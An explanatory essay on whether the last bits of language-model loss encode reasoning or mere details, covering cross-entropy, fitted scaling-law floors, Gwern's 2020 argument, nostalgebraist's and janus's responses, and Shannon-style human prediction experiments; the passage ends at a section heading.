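# The claim that the last bits of language-model loss encode the hardest reasoning

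## How language-model loss is measured and what "reducible" means

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, about four characters long on average in English. Developers train a base model, meaning one that has had no further training for conversation or reasoning, by running it over a large body of text and adjusting its parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Larger models and more training text reduce the loss, but each further reduction is smaller and takes more computation.

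People disagree about what the remaining improvement in loss consists of. The last-bits claim, which the essayist Gwern Branwen argued for in 2020, is that it lies in predictions that require inference, planning and a model of the world, so small further drops in loss would bring large gains in intelligence. The detail view is that what remains is mostly names, numbers, rare facts and other particulars that require memory or that nobody could guess. Both views concern a quantity that is harder to determine than it looks.

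### Surprisal, cross-entropy and units

If a model gives the last word of "She poured the tea into the cup" a probability of 1/4, the word's surprisal is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, and a word the model was certain of has a surprisal of zero. The loss, also called the cross-entropy, is the average surprisal over a long run of text.

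Loss calculated with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Papers use both units and report loss per token, per character or per byte. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) lists a formula for language that gives a loss of about 1.73 nats per token at the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of that year. That is 2.5 bits per token, or about 0.62 bits per character at four characters per token. Four is a rough figure: *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 4.3 characters per token in its web text, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports 4 to 5, depending on the model and the corpus. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so losses per token are comparable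 only between models that split the same text into tokens in the same way.

### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose writers continue "She poured the tea into the" with "cup" half of the time, "mug" a quarter of the time and "pot" a quarter of the time. A predictor that assigns exactly these probabilities has a loss of 1 bit when the next word is "cup" and 2 bits when it is "mug" or "pot", which averages 1.5 bits. This average is the entropy of the next word, and no predictor can achieve a lower average loss.

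Now take a flawed model that gives "cup" 1/4, "mug" 1/4 and "pot" 1/2. It pays 2 bits, 2 bits and 1 bit, and since "cup" comes half of the time its average is 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits is the divergence of the model from the true distribution (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL). The same split holds for any model q and any true distribution p. For each token, −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q), and averaging both sides over what actually comes next gives

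L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H is the entropy and KL is zero only when the model matches the true distribution exactly. Henighan and colleagues called the two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss. More scaling can shrink the reducible loss and does nothing to the irreducible loss.

The entropy in this equation is the entropy of the next token given the text before it, so it depends on how much text the predictor gets. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models over web pages and found that the average surprisal per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context. On poetry, it seemed to level off. Average surprisal is only an upper bound on the entropy, so these curves show that the entropy of web text is lower than short-context measurements suggest, but not what its value is.

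### The scaling formula and its constant

In practice researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term in N is the extra loss from limited model size, which would remain even after perfect training, and the term in D is the extra loss from finite training. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E. The fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, and the paper identifies E with the entropy of natural text.

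But E is a fitted constant, not a measurement of the text's entropy. The value 1.69 is the height at which a curve fitted to the losses of finite models would eventually flatten. For Chinchilla, the model that the same team then trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.23 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and got E = 1.82. Its formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of about 0.16 nats per token. The refit therefore raised E by 7 percent but cut the reducible loss, the quantity in dispute, by almost a third.

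Better curve-fitting only partly solves this problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard procedure's. When extrapolated far beyond the data, these alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The results also depend on the choice of formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the formula above yields a substantial floor for program code, while a rival formula called Farseer, fitted to the same runs, yields a floor close to zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving out E, as some earlier work did, changes the fitted exponent for six models of the Pythia family (a set of open models trained on the same data) by nearly a factor of two.

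Estimates of the floor have therefore varied. Kaplan and colleagues used formulas without a constant term, and guessed at an entropy of roughly 1.7 nats per token from the point where two of their trends crossed, a point they called highly uncertain. Henighan and colleagues thought even the largest language models of 2020 could not yet give a meaningful figure. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) puts the floor for recent web text at 0.317 nats per byte, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334, and names this uncertainty as its main limitation. That central figure is about 0.46 bits per character, while E = 1.69 is equivalent to about 0.6. The two numbers do not strictly conflict, because they come from different texts and models, but neither is a fixed property of English.

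Treating E, the loss floor, as the entropy of the text assumes that an infinitely large model of the same type, trained on infinite data, would predict the text as well as possible. According to a theoretical argument in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a more expressive architecture could have a lower floor than a standard one on the same text, though the paper's experiments give no clear evidence that this happens. The exact split between reducible and irreducible loss is known only for artificial text. For example, *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) uses a random source with an entropy of 5.019 nats, so all loss above that figure is reducible. For real text, E is uncertain, which makes the reducible loss uncertain, along with any claim about what percentage of it is reasoning.

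### Four blanks

Reducible loss is an average over very different predictions. Consider what a model would need in order to fill each of these blanks:

- "The committee will meet again on Wednes___"
- "The capital of Mongolia is ___"
- "The man in the next seat shook my hand and said his name was Peter ___"
- "The inspector turned from the window. The murderer, he said, was ___"

A model can complete a half-spelled word using only the patterns of English spelling. Even small models do so with near certainty, so a larger model has almost no loss left to remove.

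The capital is a recall token because a model can predict it well only if it has stored the fact that the city is Ulaanbaatar. The name can't be inferred from the preceding words. The surname is an unguessable token because neither stored facts nor inference would make it predictable. A model can still lower its loss on the surname by learning how common each surname is, so that part of the loss is reducible. The rest is irreducible because the text doesn't contain the information needed to determine which of the common surnames this particular man has.

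The murderer's name at the end of a detective novel is an inference token if the clues determine the answer and a model has to work it out from three hundred pages of alibis and train times. If the novel is famous and the training text is full of discussions of its ending, the name becomes a recall token. If the clues fit two suspects equally well, at least one bit of the loss on the name is irreducible. Tokens therefore can't be classified from a list of words, because a token's type depends on the text before it and on what the model saw in training.

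### Why a single token does not reveal its reducible loss

Reducible loss can't be measured token by token in real text, and so can't be added up by kind of token, because one observed token gives a surprisal and not an entropy. Suppose a model's loss on Peter's surname is 10 bits. The true probability of that surname may have been 1/1024, in which case the model was perfect. It may also have been 1/2, because an earlier page strongly hinted at the name, in which case 9 of the 10 bits were avoidable. Telling these cases apart would require many continuations of the same context, and a context of a few hundred words normally occurs only once.

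On a single token, a worse predictor can have a lower loss than a better one. In the tea example, if "pot" comes next, the flawed model has a loss of 1 bit and the perfect predictor has a loss of 2 bits.

A model's own uncertainty also does not indicate how much of its loss is reducible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that when a model is calibrated (tokens to which it gives 70 percent probability occur 70 percent of the time), the average entropy of its predictions equals its total loss, including any reducible part. Their example is a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequencies of tokens. It is perfectly calibrated, even though using the context could reduce its loss.

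### The gap between a small and a large model

The usual way round this is to let a larger model stand in for the unknown true distribution. Researchers run a small and a large model over the same tokens and compare. On average the entropy, which is the same for both, cancels out:

L(small) − L(large) = KL(p ‖ small) − KL(p ‖ large)

The gap is therefore the reducible loss that the larger model has removed.

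Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a version of this to sort individual tokens. Where a small model was unsure and a large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as lack of knowledge. Where both were unsure, they counted it as roughly inherent in the text. In their example, "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" has one answer, while "Vänern is ___" has many. On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, the tokens that only the larger model was sure of tended to be dates, people and technical vocabulary. This is weak evidence for the detail view, because the observation was informal, encyclopedia articles are unusually dense with such facts, and the method identifies only tokens where the larger model is close to certain.

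Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare the two models' full probability distributions, so the comparison doesn't depend on which token happened to come next. Many studies instead record only the surprisal of the observed token and average it over a category such as names. Grouping tokens by what came next can favor a model that assigns that category too much probability, just as the flawed tea model looks good whenever the word is "pot".

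A more serious limit is that the gap leaves out KL(p ‖ large), the part of the reducible loss that the large model has not removed. Suppose that a detective story has eight suspects and that both models give each of them a probability of 1/8. Both models then have a loss of 3 bits on the murderer's name, so the gap is zero and the token is grouped with Peter's surname, although a better reader could have named the culprit. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models lack some knowledge, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the size of their estimates changed with the reference model. The gap measures what some model has already learned, which is awkward for the last-bits claim because that claim is about what the best models have yet to learn.

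### Share, order, value and reach

The last-bits claim can mean at least four things, and evidence on one of them may leave the others untouched.

*Share* is how much of the reducible loss, measured in bits, falls on inference tokens. The detail view contradicts the claim most directly on this measure.

The question of *order* is whether models learn inference last, after spelling, grammar and common facts. They could do so even if inference accounted for only a tiny share of the loss. The average loss curve doesn't show the order, because its smoothness hides the short, separate steps in which Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found that models learn individual tokens.

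*Value* is how much ability comes with each bit. A bit saved on surnames lowers the loss as much as a bit saved on deductions, but it may not add as much ability. Even if inference makes up only a twentieth of the remaining loss, that twentieth could be the part that matters. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that even a small step towards the noise floor might mean a significant gain in quality. Henighan and colleagues found some evidence of this in images. When they retrained image-generating models to classify pictures, larger models classified better even at sizes where the generative loss had nearly stopped falling. They wrote that significant semantic information may lie in the "last few bits". These results do not show whether the same is true of text.

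*Reach* is whether models can learn to predict the inference tokens with any feasible amount of scaling. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times as much text would take about a hundred times the compute and cut the reducible loss from 0.23 to 0.11 nats per token. If models do learn inference last, much of the loss from inference could be in the remaining 0.11 nats.

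## Gwern's 2020 argument and nostalgebraist's objection

Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern explained this by describing what a model has to learn at each stage as its loss falls.

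### The descent from 8 bits

An untrained model gives each of the 256 possible values of a byte the same probability, so its loss is 8 bits per character. It first learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters. This lowers the loss to about 5 bits, though the output is still gibberish. Then it learns which words exist, so it can finish many half-spelled words. Once it has also learned punctuation, plurals and possessives, the loss is 3 to 4 bits.

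After spelling, the model learns which words tend to appear together. Nautical terms appear together in sea stories, and a passage that mentions Jefferson may well mention Washington. The model can put some probability on a "W" and, if the "W" appears, put nearly all the probability on "ashington" coming next. This takes the loss a little below 3 bits. The model also starts to use word order, as in "Jefferson was President after", and at around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense. By then, each further reduction of a tenth of a bit takes more training than the one before.

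The next gains are much smaller. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Any human reader would notice "he" in place of "she", yet learning to get it right lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. At a loss somewhere between 1 and 2 bits per character, the model writes text that sounds human for a few sentences. Longer passages contain inconsistencies that reveal a machine wrote them, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later. Gwern estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss, which is less than one bit in about four pages of print.

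By the estimate Gwern uses, people would score about 0.7 bits, more than 0.4 bits lower than the model. Gwern attributes that gap to failures of understanding, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer or failing to follow a dinner at which a dozen guests are scheming against each other.

Gwern warns in a footnote that the figures are only illustrative. They come from watching small networks that predict one character at a time, so the ladder is an experienced observer's sketch of the order in which models learn. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats one part of it more formally, relating how fast loss falls with more training text to how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. That fits the idea that models learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. But using distant context doesn't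 always require inference, since a model can also use it to copy an unusual name from three pages back.

Gwern argues that memorizing works at first but eventually takes too much capacity. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so a model memorizes sums early in training. The internet contains far more sums than that, and eventually the simplest way to predict them all is to add. This is a good argument wherever a rule generates the text. But no rule generates surnames or the populations of small towns, so a model can keep lowering its loss on those only by memorizing more of them.

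### "The last bits are deepest"

Gwern concludes that "the final few bits are the most valuable bits" and that they demand the most intelligence. In a footnote, Gwern reports seeing the last fractions of the loss make a substantial difference to the quality of language models' writing, perhaps because a model learns about logic, objects and the world only after the easier gains have run out.

Gwern quotes a precedent for the idea from *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), in which Collobert and colleagues asked whether a model could learn English grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2 bits per character that separated people from simple statistical models. They got 0.2 by subtracting an estimate of 1.25 bits for people from the best simple model's 1.46 bits. Gwern's quotation leaves out the 1.25, so readers cannot see where the 0.2 comes from.

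The quotation also stops before Collobert and colleagues' own answer, which was closer to no. They expected that measuring such small differences reliably could take prohibitive amounts of text. They also complained that the most frequent phrases largely determine the loss, although rare but correct phrases matter just as much for learning syntax. So instead of training their network to minimize this loss, they trained it to score a real snippet of text higher than the same snippet with its middle word replaced by another. Gwern and Collobert's team agreed that the valuable part of the loss is small but drew opposite conclusions, and the later success of models trained on plain prediction favors Gwern's.

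Gwern supports the argument with an analogy to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it or walk down thousands of steps without falling. People differ in how they handle rare, unfamiliar choices, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in jail. A small average improvement in decision-making could therefore matter a great deal if it came from better decisions in those rare cases.

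The analogy makes it plausible that a small quantity can have a large value, but it doesn't hold for what drives learning. People take care over important decisions because bad ones have serious consequences. In training, mispredicting a pronoun adds exactly its surprisal to the loss, however much depends on it, so important tokens get no extra weight. Gwern also concedes that some problems are so rare that a learner can do no better than memorize them, and places the problems that reward generalization in the middle of the range.

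Of the four readings of the last-bits claim, Gwern plainly asserts value and order, saying that the last bits are worth the most and that models learn them last. It is less clear whether Gwern asserts share. Gwern says "everything" is in the missing 0.4 bits, but then lists only failures of reasoning and common sense. The essay's own numbers make it hard to accept that list as complete. If each kind of inconsistency adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss, it would take more than 4,000 kinds to add up to 0.4 bits. There may be that many, but far fewer kinds of error about names and facts could add up to the same amount, and Gwern gives no breakdown. Gwern had doubts about reach, the last of the four readings.

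### One pronoun and one surname

A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability has 1 bit more loss on the pronoun in the Janelle sentence than a model that is certain of "she". Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, which agrees with Gwern's "less than 0.02".

Each kind of token's share of the loss depends heavily on how often it appears. Suppose that a corpus has one pronoun like the one in Gwern's sentence for every 1,000 characters, about half a printed page, and also one new surname, which adds 10 bits to the loss. These rates are assumptions, and a novel would have more of the pronouns and a newspaper more of the surnames. Over a million characters, guessing the pronouns by coin flip would add 1,000 bits, and the surnames would add 10,000. If the pronouns appeared as often as in Gwern's sentence, once every 73 characters, they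 would add about 13,700 bits, more than the surnames.

Most of the loss on a surname is irreducible. If 8 of the 10 bits are, the surnames still account for 2,000 bits of reducible loss at the assumed rates, compared with 1,000 for the pronouns.

Suppose two models have identical losses after each improves by 1,000 bits on this text. One has learned to match pronouns to people, so it can now follow who did what in any story. The other has learned better which surnames are common, so it needs 9 bits for each instead of 10. The second improvement might be more useful for searching parish registers, but the first is more useful for almost everything else. Inference can therefore account for a small share of the bits and still be highly valuable.

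The calculation also shows how quickly a skill's contribution to the loss shrinks once a model has learned it. A model that gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.99 incurs a loss of about 0.015 bits each time, or 15 bits in a million characters, down from 1,000. At that point pronouns are no longer part of the last bits, and any inference still in them must involve something harder.

The best-known example of something harder is the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. They recorded the conversation in March 2023, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever argues that the better a model predicts such words, the better it must understand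 the book.

This is a strong argument that such understanding is valuable, but it also shows how little the understanding may affect the loss. Choosing among eight suspects takes 3 bits, which is 0.000006 bits per character in a novel of 500,000 characters. A model would reduce its loss by the same amount if it predicted three surnames one bit better each. Sutskever then said that GPT-4 predicts the next word better than earlier models, but average prediction can improve without any improvement on the murderer's name. In the same conversation, Sutskever said that reasoning was not yet at the level of GPT-4's other abilities and that ordinary progress would probably improve it. Sutskever's emphasis had changed by November 2025, when the Dwarkesh Podcast released its *Ilya Sutskever* episode. There Sutskever described a move from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research" and said that models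 generalize "dramatically worse than people".

### Gwern's doubts, and whether GPT-3 halved the loss

Gwern called the argument "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, and compared it to a magic trick. Computer science has many methods that could solve any problem in theory but would need an impossibly large computer, and Gwern thought text prediction might be another. Subtle things like logic might leave so faint a trace in text that learning them would take more text than exists. The models might be far too small, or have the wrong architecture for abstraction. Or a model might spend its whole training on the surface of the text, absorbing ever more facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition". This last possibility is the detail view, although Gwern is the best-known advocate of the opposing claim.

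GPT-3's success settled the matter for Gwern. His case on this point therefore rests on a single comparison between how far the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and how much ability the newer model gained. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73.

The two numbers appear to be in different units, bits and nats. Gwern got 3.3 bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10. Perplexity is another way to express loss, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. The 1.73 comes from a formula, 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is the training compute. Brown and colleagues (2020) fitted this curve in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, as a continuation of one from Kaplan and colleagues, who define loss in nats. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size also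 supports this reading. It gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, and 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10.

Measured in the same unit throughout, the loss fell by about 25 percent, from 2.30 to 1.73 nats per token (3.32 to 2.50 bits). Perplexity, however, nearly halved, from 10 to about 5.7.

Even the 25 percent is approximate, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were almost certainly tested on different texts. GPT-2's figure is for WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a mixture of 60 percent filtered web crawl and 22 percent expanded WebText, with the rest from books and Wikipedia. They tracked its loss on their own held-out data.

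Two published tests allow a direct comparison. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of edited text, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, so loss fell by about 16 percent. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage and needs the whole paragraph to do it, perplexity fell from 8.63 to 3.00, so loss fell by 49 percent. The last-bits claim would predict this larger gain on the test that depends on distant context, but the support is modest. The missing word has often appeared earlier in the passage, so finding it can be closer to copying than to deduction. A model also loses points on LAMBADA for continuing the sentence sensibly when it should have ended it, and some of the gain may come from avoiding that error.

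The correction doesn't weaken Gwern's argument and may strengthen it. If GPT-3's new abilities came with a 25 percent fall in loss rather than 50 percent, each percentage point brought more ability than Gwern thought. Gwern also projected that a thousand times more compute would reduce the loss to 1.24, a further fall of 28 percent, which is slightly more than the corrected 25 percent. But the formula behind this projection has no constant term, so it treats all of the loss as reducible and becomes too optimistic as the loss approaches its real floor. Gwern also extended the formula to human-level prediction, assuming that people's prediction error is half of GPT-3's, and got 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, but called that extrapolation irresponsible.

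GPT-3's lower loss brought both more factual knowledge and more flexibility, and the average loss does not show how much of the improvement was reasoning. Brown and colleagues raised the worry that a lower loss might come only from "spurious details" of the training text, and answered that performance had improved across a wide range of tasks. One of those tasks was a set of trivia questions, on which GPT-3's score rose smoothly with model size. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models absorb more knowledge.

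### nostalgebraist's fourth step

The sharpest early criticism came from someone who accepted most of the argument. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling with more compute and data, and nobody needs a new idea to make that happen.
2. It could keep falling all the way to the entropy of the text.
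3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on an advanced branch of geometry, or play every part in a debate among leading economists.
4. Models become smarter quickly enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who ran a chatbot on successive GPT models, agreed with the first three and rejected the fourth. Nothing in them says whether a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute or a number with a hundred zeros. The abilities that people care about might all sit in a "tiny sliver of loss" just above the entropy. The sliver could be so thin that researchers would need vastly larger test sets even to tell it apart from sampling noise, which is close to what had worried Collobert and colleagues ten years earlier.

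The sliver is hypothetical, and nostalgebraist did not measure it. It is still awkward for the last-bits claim, because if models learn the most valuable things last, as Gwern argued, those things also take the most scaling to reach. Nostalgebraist planned a final part of the post, never written, to suggest how this could happen. The structure of text might be shaped like a pancake, with broad directions that models of ordinary size can learn and a thin one that only enormous models can resolve. Gains from scaling would slow once models had learned the broad directions, and the high-level abilities could lie in the thin one.

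The argument then depends on whether larger models had already been getting smarter. nostalgebraist thought the evidence for this was poor. To test GPT-3, Brown and colleagues mostly put a few solved examples into the prompt and let the model continue. A larger model may do better on such a test because it is better at the task, or because it is better at guessing which task is intended. BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, was given some direct training on each task and did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks where Brown and colleagues compared them. So either the prompts hid most of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size had added little.

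nostalgebraist also disputed the order of learning. Surprisal rises steeply as a probability approaches zero, so training rewards a model most for repairing its worst predictions. Raising the right word from 1 percent to 2 percent saves a full bit, while raising it from 90 to 91 percent saves less than a sixtieth of a bit. On this view a model becomes passable at everything early on and then improves at everything together, with no stage at which the easy material is finished and reasoning begins. As an illustration, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of US presidents and looked at their predictions for each next name. The smaller ones often ranked the right name among their top ten guesses, even though they gave it a low probability. Someone who looked only at the first guess would have concluded that they did not know the order at all.

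This weakens Gwern's account of skills being learned one after another, but some order remains. Skills that improve at the same time can still reach a useful level at very different points.

nostalgebraist wrote the post in July 2021 and published it that November, with an introduction saying that nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed every claim. It corrected the claim that nobody knew how to get at what GPT models could really do. P-tuning, a method published in March 2021 that adjusts the prompt by training, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. nostalgebraist also corrected the claim that sudden jumps in performance were nearly unknown, having written it without being aware of BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied and often very hard tasks. BIG-Bench's organizers had presented two examples of tasks that improved smoothly with model size and two that improved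 abruptly at around 100 billion parameters. nostalgebraist did not correct the four steps or the sliver. The two sections meant to examine whether GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2 were never written.

Some of the post's forecasts have held up better than others. nostalgebraist correctly expected future models to have a high impact and to automate routine work with language. The post quotes a film summary by GPT-3 in which the wizard Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in a hospital, and nostalgebraist predicts that GPT-4 will make that kind of mistake "a little less often". Sutskever told Huang that GPT-4 no longer misunderstood questions in the silly ways that earlier models had, but that unexpected mistakes were still the main obstacle to its usefulness. This roughly matches nostalgebraist's prediction, though the improvement was larger than "a little" suggests.

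nostalgebraist was wrong about reasoning, having predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, that abstract reasoning would remain a relative weakness and that little would come of it. Sutskever already described GPT-4 as far better at mathematics, including long derivations, and later models improved much further. This does not settle the dispute over step four, because developers had by then added other kinds of training to text prediction, so a lower loss may not have produced these abilities.

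### janus on long chains of steps

The most substantial reply was a comment by janus, another pseudonymous writer who had experimented extensively with GPT-3. janus agreed that step four was the crux, and argued that a small, smooth improvement on single tokens can produce a sudden improvement on whole tasks. If a task needs 100 acceptable tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right with a probability of 0.9 has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing it. At 0.99 per token, the chance is 37 percent, and at 0.999 it is 90 percent.

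These probabilities convert directly into loss if each step has only one acceptable token and the model's chance of producing it is the probability it assigns to it:

| Probability of the right token | Loss per token | Loss over 100 tokens | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.152 bits | 15.2 bits | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 bits | 1.45 bits | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 bits | 0.14 bits | 90% |

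The first improvement saves ten times as many bits as the second, but the second adds more to the success rate, raising it by 54 percentage points while saving about a hundredth of a bit per token. This is the clearest arithmetic in favor of the idea that the last bits are worth the most. janus also had some evidence for it from experiments with collaborators, in which larger models were dramatically better at solving mathematics problems in several steps, while their accuracy at solving a problem in a single step rose more gradually.

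Nathan Lambert made the same case in 2024 in Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*. He compared text generation with chip manufacturing, where a process may have a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about 37 percent of the output is usable. If each succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent is usable. He argued that small changes in loss "could be disproportionately valuable" for the same reason. He did not conclude that scaling leads to human-level AI, and called that part of the story fiction.

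Neither version specifies what kind of token the remaining loss consists of. The calculation gives the same gain whether a model copies digits more reliably or reasons better. The reduction in loss also has to occur on the steps of the task, since better guesses at surnames will not help with an algebra problem. The calculation assumes, too, that every step is equally likely to fail. A reader commenting on Lambert's article points out that a 1 percent error rate could also mean that 99 steps are easy and one is beyond the model, or that the same missing skill causes every failure. In those cases the success rate stays near zero until the model can do the hard step, however reliable it becomes on the others.

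nostalgebraist had not considered the argument before and took it seriously, but raised a puzzle. Writing ordinary prose also takes many steps, so why does the quality of prose improve so smoothly with size? Part of the answer was that a slightly odd word does not ruin a paragraph in the way that a wrong digit ruins a sum. The other part was that even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. janus's effect appears only while the probability for each step is passing through the critical range, somewhere between 0.9 and 0.999 for a task of 100 steps. Every task of this kind must pass through that range at some size, and nostalgebraist thought that this might explain why GPT-3's arithmetic had improved so abruptly.

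Their remaining disagreement was about what the models were doing when they seemed to reason. janus had asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28 percent of the time with a plain description of the task, 50 percent with ten worked examples, and 76 percent when janus formatted the request like Python documentation. janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but could not always use the skill. nostalgebraist suspected that it had no sorting procedure, only many compressed memories of programming tutorials, whose average was usually a sorted list. On this view, a real procedure would not depend so much on how the request was worded.

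nostalgebraist expected such compressed memorizing to keep lowering the loss for a long time, and to imitate abstraction better and better as it did so, before any weakness in the models' ability to reason became visible. That is the detail view in a stronger form, since even tokens that look like inference could be yielding to memory. janus replied that GPT-3 could reproduce chains of reasoning about situations that had never come up before, and that the open question was how far compressed memorizing would carry over to general intelligence.

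## People against models at guessing the next word

Gwern treats a human score of about 0.7 bits per character as the standard that models have yet to reach. Researchers long assumed that people predicted text better than machines. In the 1990s Kontoyiannis asked what made humans so much more efficient than machines at estimating the entropy of text. Mahoney wrote in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that predicting text as well as a human was equivalent to solving artificial intelligence.

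### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used people as predictors to estimate the entropy of English, because anyone who speaks a language knows an enormous amount about its statistics. The player saw a passage up to some point and kept guessing the next character, one of the 26 letters or a space, until the guess was right. In one run of 102 characters, the player needed a single guess 79 times and more than five guesses only eight times.

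The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage, because someone who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the text from the numbers. Shannon used this to put bounds on the entropy. If qᵢ is the fraction of characters that took i guesses, the entropy F satisfies

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose a player gets 80 percent of characters on the first guess and the other 20 percent on the second. Every character may have been an 80:20 choice between two letters, for an entropy of 0.72 bits per character. Alternatively, 60 percent of the characters could have been certain and the rest even choices between two letters, for an entropy of 0.4 bits. Both cases give the same guess counts, and their entropies are the upper and lower bounds.

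For the main test, Shannon took passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the player consult letter-frequency tables, a list of common words and a dictionary. Given about 100 characters of preceding text, the player guessed the next character correctly on the first try 80 percent of the time. The lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

Only the upper bound is a loss that a player could certainly have achieved. Someone who always gave their first guess the same probability, their second guess the same lower probability, and so on, would have a loss of 1.3 bits. A player who could also tell easy letters from hard ones would do better. The lower bound, 0.6 bits, limits how well any predictor could do with that much context. Shannon proved it only for a player who always guesses in the best order, but he believed, based on rough calculations, that it held for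 people too.

To estimate where the true value might lie between the bounds, Mahoney tested a text-compression program, whose exact loss is easy to calculate, on the same guessing game. On the largest sample, of 731,000 characters, the program's actual loss was 63 percent of the way from the lower bound to the upper. The same position between Shannon's bounds would be about 1.04 bits. The percentage fell as the sample grew, and Mahoney concluded that the entropy of English was 1.1 bits or less.

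### Cover and King's bets

Guess counts don't record how confident the player was. In 1978 Cover and King had players bet instead. A player divides their capital among the 27 possible characters and gets back 27 times the amount bet on the correct one. Betting equally on every character leaves the capital unchanged, and the best long-run strategy is to bet on each character in proportion to its probability. The player's prediction loss per character is then log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, minus the average number of times the capital doubles per character.

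Twelve people bet on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography. They could read the whole book up to that point and consult statistical models, and they spent an average of five hours each. The average player's loss was 1.59 bits per character and the best player's was 1.29. Pooling their bets gave 1.25. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports this figure as the first improvement on Shannon's method. Collobert's team later used 1.25 as its estimate for people.

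Seventy-five characters is about one line of print, so these numbers are rough, but unlike Shannon's bounds, they measure how well people predicted. A recurrent neural network, a kind of model older than GPT, later did about as well as the best player on the same passage, scoring 1.31 bits when it kept adjusting its weights as it read the book.

### Where the 0.7 comes from

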